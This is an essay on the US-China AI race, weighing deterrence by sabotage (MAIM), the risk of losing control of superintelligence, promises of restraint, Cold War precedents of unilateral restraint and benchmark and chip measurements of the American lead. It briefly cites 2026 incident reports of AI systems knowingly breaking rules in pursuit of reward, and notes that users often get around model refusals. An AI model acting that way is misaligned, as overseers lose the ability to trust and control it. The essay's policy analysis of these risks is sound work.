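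Weapons take longer to build than AI models. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, grants that AI might produce a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but somebody would then have to design the factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train an army to use the drones. A six-month lead would leave little time for that unless robots did most of the work. Cyberweapons are the main exception because they need no factories, so a short lead probably matters most there.

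### Nuclear weapons

Fearon mainly argues that AI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it very hard to invade. Before 1945, he writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side with a weaker army can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

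To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make this harder with cheap measures such as decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop, partly because of American work on missile defence.

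Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People who guess whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be confident. But Fearon answers that if AI could do anything that physics allows, nobody could trust even their own government with it, and the sensible policy would be to stop the work everywhere rather than race.

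His argument applies to little beyond the survival of nuclear-armed states. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly strengthen an ordinary military campaign, at least for a while. If the United States came second in AI, it could therefore lose a war over Taiwan without its own survival being at risk. Such a defeat could be ruinous for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons.

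### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that fears a rival's strategic monopoly may act on that fear even if no such monopoly is achievable. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build their strategy on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt chaired the 2021 national security commission on AI. Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they proposed the strategy and now leads AI at Meta.

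A US Manhattan Project for superintelligence would endanger China if the United States lost control of the result, and would leave China at its rival's mercy if the United States kept control. China therefore has a reason to stop such a project in either case, and the United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese one. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

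A state could start with espionage and go on to covert sabotage, for example by making a rival's chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

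Deterrence is meant for great powers, which have a lot to lose. Terrorists and rogue states are less predictable, so the strategy's second part, nonproliferation, tries to keep them from getting dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, guard model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and make companies block malicious use. This also supports deterrence, because MAIM works only if every state with a large stock of chips behaves fairly rationally. The third part, competitiveness, covers what states may still compete over, such as military use of AI and economic growth. It includes making chips at home, since a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

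Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. But if mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works, it weakens the case against unilateral restraint, since a country that slows down can still sabotage a rival's project. The United States is ahead, so its projects are the more likely targets.

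Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one data centre, and may eventually let a country train frontier models without a large cluster that spies can find. Sabotage would then only delay superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would read a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied. So in the long run MAIM needs the kind of verification that they say a moratorium lacks. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives each side the leverage to demand it.

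It is also unclear what would trigger an attack, because AI improves gradually, without an event as obvious as a nuclear launch. Both governments would have to believe beforehand that a certain kind of project was intolerable, and each would have to know that the other believed it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the steps of escalation and to separate dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. But they do not offer a measurable red line, and they list defining thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no final solution.

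The most serious worry is escalation. If security improves until hackers can no longer get in, missiles are the only threat left, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have seldom had much effect in real wars. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They recommend better cyberweapons and data centres far from cities, and they note that training runs often fail on their own, which would give saboteurs cover. That cover lowers the risk of retaliation, but it also weakens deterrence, because a government that blames bad luck has not learned that its rival is willing to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about whether MAIM or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

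Perhaps neither country would attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They make an exception for a visible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Leaders are less likely to dismiss superintelligence now that the White House lists it among its top priorities.

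### The trap in the premises

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) accepts the premises of the case for racing but argues that they are reasons not to race. A race to superintelligence makes sense only if the winner gets a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But a government that understands this will see a rival's project as a threat to its existence.

This creates a dilemma over secrecy. If China can steal the American work, it can keep pace, and the race gains America little. If it cannot, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to run such a project without a serious risk of war:

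- **China has not noticed what superintelligence could do.** In that case it is not racing, and America has no need to.
- **America keeps the project secret.** This is unlikely to work, because a project of that size uses too much power, equipment and staff.
- **China thinks it might win.** Then the race is close, and America has no spare time for safety.

The same premises raise the danger of losing control. An AI that can defeat every army in the world is the worst possible one to lose control of. It would also probably have to improve very fast, because otherwise rivals would either keep up or see the threat coming and intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones may not work on much stronger systems.

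Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would race anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing is the smaller risk. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the choice. The example also leaves out the risk of war, which would reverse the choice if racing raised that risk by more than 10 percentage points and war were equally bad. The argument for racing therefore depends on how China would respond both to American restraint and to an American project.

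The trap applies only to people who hold the extreme premise. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual advantages has less reason to fear a pre-emptive strike and can still want to be ahead. Katzke and Futerman do not object to this, since a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But such a person cannot also claim that coming second by a few months would be fatal.

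Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If a race makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of ability, or to use them for safety work, before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if nobody can stop when a model fails. Advocates of racing answer that safety researchers need frontier models because results from weaker ones may not carry over, which is a good reason to have advanced models but not to replace them sooner.

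They also doubt that solving the control problem would be enough. People could still misuse an AI that obeyed them perfectly, or the losing side could start a war to avoid defeat. Laws, treaties and public debate can reduce these dangers, but they require time and some openness, and a race leaves less of both. A race could also destabilize nuclear deterrence well before anyone built superintelligence, by helping each side find the other's submarines and shortening the time for decisions in a crisis.

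In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues discuss these dangers together, and stress that besides war and loss of control, the United States could simply lose. They see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence and, like Werner, fear that talk of a race could start one. On loss of control, they cite newer evidence than the earlier papers did. Incident reports from the summer of 2026 by OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and the UK AI Security Institute show, in their view, that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such incidents fall far short of a permanent loss of control, but they make it harder to assume that systems built in a hurry would obey.

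Rendall and colleagues recommend steps a country could safely take alone. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the United States could give away its methods for making AI safe. During the Cold War, it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### A promise not to use the advantage

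*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States keep developing AI but show that it would never use the technology to threaten another country's survival. This restraint applies to the country's aims and would not slow development. It is meant to make preventive war less likely, which is in America's own interest.

Such a promise is hard to believe, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Making a sacrifice up front would prove little, since an aggressive government has the most to gain from avoiding an early war and would willingly make the same sacrifice. Patell and Guest describe two deeper problems. The gains from breaking the promise might far exceed any penalty that seems large today, and the government's intentions might change because a new president took office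 or because overwhelming power changed the old one.

They suggest several ways to back the promise up:

- Congress could require its own consultation before any first strike. It would have to word the law carefully. An earlier bill covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which an automated attack might not.
- Developers could train AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But users often get around such refusals, and outsiders could not easily check that no unrestricted copy existed.
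- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

The last idea is the strongest because America would lose something real if it broke the promise. It is also the least likely to happen, as Patell and Guest more or less admit.

They conclude that no current measure would reassure a rival that was sure America would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. A real rival would be unsure of both, and of whether such an advantage is possible. Suppose Beijing assigned a probability of one half to each of three claims: that the advantage is possible, that America will get it, and that America would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall danger would be one in eight. A promise that halved the last probability would lower the danger to one in sixteen, which might be enough to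 prevent a strike even if Beijing did not fully believe the promise.

American officials and company leaders have made the promise harder to believe. President Trump's AI plan called for unchallenged technological dominance, and Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority". Chinese military researchers have treated even AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go, as an extension of American state power, so the Chinese government would probably read such statements as national policy.

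Even if Beijing fully believed an American promise, the promise would deal with only half of the MAIM problem. China would no longer have to fear an American victory, but it would still have to fear America losing control of its AI. Reassuring rivals about America's aims therefore works better if America can also show that it is developing AI carefully.

### The best case for a lead

The best case for a lead in AI is defensive and does not depend on world domination. Fearon expects countermeasures to most new weapons, but they take time to build, and a country that is ahead in AI has more time to build them. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before rivals had an equivalent, so that the partners could fix their software. The defensive case is strongest if the rival will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose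 racing, deny that anyone can be certain of that, and take no position on what a country should do if it were certain.

A lead can also give a country time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped, whereas a country level with its rival would have to choose between safety and staying in the race. His plan assumes a government willing to use up some of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also object that Aschenbrenner expects China to wait quietly while America pulls ahead.

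Kreps argues that a faster and more open race would shorten the most dangerous period, the long and uncertain one before AGI, when each side can misjudge what the other has. Brundage replies in the same volume that competition is already making companies cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a country that hopes to win a race has strong reasons to keep its work secret.

The country that is ahead in AI has more bargaining power because it can offer to slow down, which is worth something to a rival that fears being left behind. But a larger lead also threatens the rival more. If China came to believe that America was about to become unbeatable, it might prefer sabotage to a deal, so the time to bargain is before the lead looks decisive.

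## Historical cases of one-sided restraint

In 1949 the United States could have tried to bargain over the hydrogen bomb before either side had one, but it decided to build the bomb. In later decades it held back on nuclear tests, biological weapons and short-range nuclear weapons, sometimes without any promise from Moscow. This history shows how one authoritarian rival responded, though it cannot show how China would respond to restraint in AI. Archives and defectors have since revealed much that Washington could not see at the time.

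### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Several officials and physicists, including Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", though nobody yet knew how to build one. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and its power has no built-in limit because its makers can keep adding fuel.

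The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed developing it anyway. They still wanted the country to compete, and in the same report they called for more nuclear material and for atomic weapons for use on the battlefield.

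They disagreed about what to promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted to renounce the Super unconditionally. They hoped the example would help limit war, but their argument did not depend on the Soviets following it. They wrote that building the weapon would not deter Moscow from building one too, and that if Moscow used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

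The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, preferred conditional restraint. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. The pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb to know it worked, and others could probably detect the test from a distance.

In The New York Review of Books in 1982, McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, described how President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Truman's final meeting, in January 1950, lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it. His advisers nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice".

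Both countries succeeded within six years.

| Date | Country | Yield | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | Two-stage, an 80-ton device too heavy to use |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 400 kilotons | Layered, small enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | Two-stage, easy to adapt for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage, small enough for an aircraft |

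In a two-stage bomb, the radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Only this design allows almost unlimited yields. The Soviets tested a simpler thermonuclear bomb nine months after the first American two-stage test, and their own two-stage bomb three years after it. People who argue about Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb tend to cite whichever gap supports their position.

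In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still test their two-stage bomb in November 1955, and the United States starts a crash programme when it detects the smaller Soviet test of August 1953. At the speed of the real programme, the United States has its own superbomb by April 1956, or perhaps by September 1955 with the better computers of those years. York argued that a few months either way would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into an arsenal takes years. In the meantime, the United States would have had its atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton one tested in November 1952.

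York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because no American test would have shown them that a better design existed. Newer evidence weakens this hopeful scenario. York treated the layered bomb of 1953 as a dead end, but Wellerstein and Geist (2017) report in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that by August 1955 the Soviets had a layered bomb ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. It needed about four times as much nuclear explosive as the two-stage bomb, so they could have built only a few. Still, they might have had a megaton weapon before the United States.

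This would have badly embarrassed an American president, and Bundy rejects York's case for that reason, finding it persuasive technically but not politically. The military balance would hardly have changed. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says the United States had about 1,000 atomic bombs in 1953 and the Soviet Union had roughly a tenth as many.

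Historians have found little reason to think that Stalin would have matched an American renunciation. Bundy notes that Oppenheimer and his ally James Conant never gave solid grounds for hoping he would. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway writes that Stalin was deliberately stubborn because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Moscow would have taken American restraint for either a trick or stupidity, and would have pressed on in both cases.

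The timing of the Soviet decisions suggests that American restraint might have slowed them down. In 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs sent Moscow an account of American research on the hydrogen bomb. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort, which did not exist, and strengthened their own. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the nuclear project, did nothing until Truman's announcement, then asked for draft decrees at once. Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. Beria had been busy with the first atomic test, so he might have turned to the hydrogen bomb soon anyway. I think American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb but not led the Soviets to give it up.

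Bundy's main complaint is that nobody gave Truman a third option, which was to propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Each side could have monitored the ban from outside the other's territory while its own theorists kept working. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted, but the offer could have worked only before the first test, and the US government never studied it.

### Stopping nuclear tests

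In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for a while without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests, and called on the other two to follow. They completed their own planned tests first, the Soviets resumed testing in reply, and all three had stopped by early November.

The halt lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it exploded a bomb within two days. It exploded about 50 more in little over two months, including the largest ever detonated, at 50 megatons. The Soviets had spent months preparing the series in secret while their diplomats were negotiating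 a ban. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but needed until April 1962 to begin a large series in the atmosphere. Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

In March 1962 President Kennedy said he would never again offer an uninspected moratorium on nuclear tests, but on 10 June 1963 he offered something close to one. He announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. This was safer than the 1958 halt because it covered only tests that everyone could detect, and American laboratories could stay in practice by testing underground. Negotiators in Moscow then needed less than two weeks to agree on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections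 to allow. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

The psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended this kind of opening in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called his scheme Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

1. A country announces that it intends to reduce tension, and then announces each step before taking it.
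2. It chooses steps that its rival can check and that leave its ability to retaliate intact.
3. It invites the rival to respond in kind but carries out each step on schedule, whether or not the rival has agreed.
4. If the rival responds, the steps get bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the country resists that particular move and keeps the offer open.

A suspicious government can dismiss one concession as propaganda, but a long series is harder to explain away. This approach suits a trust game, but against a rival that would rather race, it mainly limits the losses of the side showing restraint.

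In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni read the events of 1963 as a test of this idea. After Kennedy's speech, Soviet newspapers printed the full text, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments then agreed on a hotline, the test ban and a sale of American wheat before relations stopped improving in the autumn.

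The steps required little sacrifice, as Etzioni acknowledged. The United States had recently finished a large series of atmospheric tests and did not need another soon. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders the previous October, and Khrushchev had agreed to host the test-ban talks before Kennedy spoke. GRIT may have helped two governments that already wanted to reduce tensions, but one episode is not enough evidence that it would sway a government that did not.

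The Soviet Union later tried one-sided restraint itself. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. Sidney Drell, in *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger* (2000), quotes Sakharov's last interview, from 1989, in which he still thought that a permanent Soviet halt would make it "politically necessary" for the West to respond. Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, and a year later Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests. Sakharov's opinion is consistent with his view of Stalin if voters and legislators can push a democracy to reciprocate, since nobody could push Stalin. In that case a democracy that goes first cannot count on similar pressure on an authoritarian rival.

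### Biological weapons

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could cover very large areas, which is evidence that the weapons could work. The United States could still give them up because it had nuclear weapons, which Nixon's advisers believed already deterred a biological attack.

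In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded around 1973 that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

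In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some prominent American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, another senior defector, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and assumed the Americans had hidden their own programme better. Sakharov thought Soviet leaders would have reacted in much the same way if the United States had renounced the hydrogen bomb.

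This case is the strongest historical example for opponents of unilateral restraint, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty, cheated on a huge scale and got away with it for almost two decades. Still, the deception did the United States little military harm. The Soviets never used the weapons against it, and American nuclear forces gave them a strong reason not to. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from smallpox, although more defensive research might have.

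The larger problem was the danger that the programme created for everyone, including the risk of accidents and, after the Soviet collapse, of unpaid scientists selling what they knew. American restraint neither caused nor prevented that danger. A disaster that begins in a rival's laboratory can spread to the country that held back, and so can a loss of control over AI.

### The withdrawals of 1991

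After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, US officials feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, which were short-range weapons meant for use on the battlefield and at sea. A treaty would have taken years, so on 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviets to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

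By some estimates, the two sides together took about 17,000 weapons out of service, probably more than any arms treaty had removed so quickly. They agreed on no inspections and did not exchange detailed figures. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, but without inspections nobody could establish whether it had. Russia still has many more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States.

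The Americans gave up little that they still wanted. Many of the land-based weapons had been meant to stop a Warsaw Pact invasion through Germany, and the Pact had dissolved. Gorbachev also had his own reason to respond, since he already needed to bring warheads back from restless republics, and Bush's speech made that easier.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Value to the United States | Could it see cheating? | Soviet or Russian response |
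|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 (proposed) | Potentially high | Yes, at the first test | Unknown, probably a delay |
| All nuclear tests, 1958 | Moderate | Large tests yes, preparations no | Matched for almost three years |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low for the time being | Yes | Matched, then a lasting treaty |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Hardly | Signed a treaty and cheated |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Only in part | Matched, perhaps incompletely |

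Limits held up best when rivals could see whether they were being kept. Even then, a rival could prepare in secret and abandon the limit when it chose, as the Soviet Union did in 1961 when it ended the nuclear test moratorium begun in 1958. The American and Soviet withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 went well with very little verification because both governments wanted them. The harm done by cheating depended more on how useful the weapon was than on verification.

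In every case the United States would have kept a nuclear arsenal that could devastate the Soviet Union. The record therefore provides no direct evidence about a country that gives up its only protection, and it probably never will, because governments do not do that voluntarily. Whether these cases apply to AI depends on the dispute over decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AI, a country that slows down is in roughly the position that Oppenheimer's committee described. But none of these cases is a good guide if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power.

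AI is also harder to observe than a nuclear test. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what is being trained there. In this respect, a secret AI project would be more like Biopreparat, which had a civilian cover, than a 10-megaton explosion. An American offer modelled on GRIT, for example in the 2026 talks with China, would have to concern something Beijing could check.

### The nuclear record in the AI debate

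In *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison reports that American security experts almost unanimously want their country to stay ahead in AI. He quotes Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state with whom he wrote about AI arms control, as claiming that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Truman's decision fits this claim, and Nixon's does not really contradict it, because Nixon did not think Soviet biological weapons threatened America's survival as long as it had nuclear weapons.

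But Allison also does not think talking to China is futile. The United States and the Soviet Union were deadly enemies, yet both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and each wanted the other's weapons under tight control. Under the 1972 treaty on missile defence, each gave up systems it could have built because the other did too. Kennedy predicted 25 to 30 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. This restraint was conditional, and most of it came after both sides had armed themselves heavily, so it supports a deal between two advanced AI powers more than it supports one of them stopping first.

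Allison considers the differences between AI and nuclear weapons more important than the similarities. Governments invented and owned nuclear weapons and employed the people who understood them, whereas private companies develop AI and decide which models to train and which risks to accept. A president could have cancelled the Super by refusing to fund it, but to slow AI he would have to restrain firms competing for enormous profits. Allison called proposals to nationalise these firms "sheer fantasy" and doubted that Washington would manage to limit AI without a catastrophe first.

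A country also gives up more by holding back when a technology has commercial value. Oppenheimer's committee could say that the Super had no known civilian use, so the country would lose only a weapon by renouncing it. A country that stopped developing AI would also lose medical and economic benefits, and its rival would have non-military reasons to continue. Pacing avoids part of this loss because companies can keep selling their existing models and improving how they are used.

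Finally, AI changes much faster. York could dismiss a gap of a few months because a country needed years to build bombs in large numbers. A company can copy a finished model onto thousands of chips almost at once, so a short delay could matter more in AI, especially in cyberwarfare. But the Soviets learned from American secrets and announcements. If Chinese labs similarly depend on American advances, as Gan's model assumes, an American slowdown would slow them too, even if Beijing did not want to slow down.

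## Measurements of the American lead and the price of slowing

Analysts can't date a lead in AI as exactly as historians can date the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, so they compare how capable each country's models are, how much compute it has, how many chips it makes and how widely people use its AI. The United States is months ahead in models but years ahead in chips, and how much it would lose by slowing down depends largely on which of these leads matters more.

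### Months between models

To measure a lead in months, testers give a Chinese model the same tasks as older American models and find the American one with the closest score. The lead is the time between the two releases. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies this method to a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it trailed by about six months. In hacking, it matched an American model from February 2026, a gap of four months.

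The size of the measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On one set of contest problems in mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On CAISI's own private test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The mathematics problems have become too easy to separate the best models. Developers can also train on public tests, which makes private ones more trustworthy.

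Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. The Decoder, a news site, reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these models are Chinese.

| Source of estimate | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
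| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

Anthropic's May 2026 estimate of "at least several months" fits this range. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but Epoch AI's figures are close to CAISI's.

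In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind American models at cyberattacks. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got to step 17 of 32, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four.

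Mowshowitz also said that the months have become "denser". When AI improves faster, a six-month lead means a bigger difference in ability, so a lead can shrink in months while the gap in ability stays the same or grows.

### Compute, chips and adoption

The American lead in compute is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the shares at 77% and 12%. Counting by owner instead of location, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

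Chip production explains most of the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Analysts compare output using the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit. Huawei's output is equivalent to 0.88 million H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis with nearly the same figure, 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tight controls and benefits from them, but Epoch AI, an outside group, reached a similar result.

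These percentages do not compare the two countries' total compute. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design and the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. They also cover only one year's production, while total compute includes chips from earlier years.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei. Together, these advantages would leave Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's if it relied on Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, its output would reach about 11%.

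Adoption is hardest to measure. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue understates the use of Chinese models, because a company can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely because the models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. It also found that much of this use is hard to track.

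China may be better placed to use AI in factories. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's, and that China had added over ten times as much generating capacity as America in 2024. These advantages could matter a great deal if the two countries' models were about equally good.

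### Parrack's calculation

Parrack argues, in a piece for the research organisation Forethought, that the United States has room to pace its frontier research. The argument starts from the claim that America has about nine times China's compute. The leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. The two ratios can differ because several labs share American compute and because, as Epoch AI points out, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs.

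A lab with 3.5 times the compute cannot do research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests that it might be about 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable AI. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so this estimate fits a rule that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The next table applies that rule to an American lab that cuts back, with the Chinese lab's research compute and speed both set to 1.

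| American lab's research compute | Share of its full research compute | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 1.9 |
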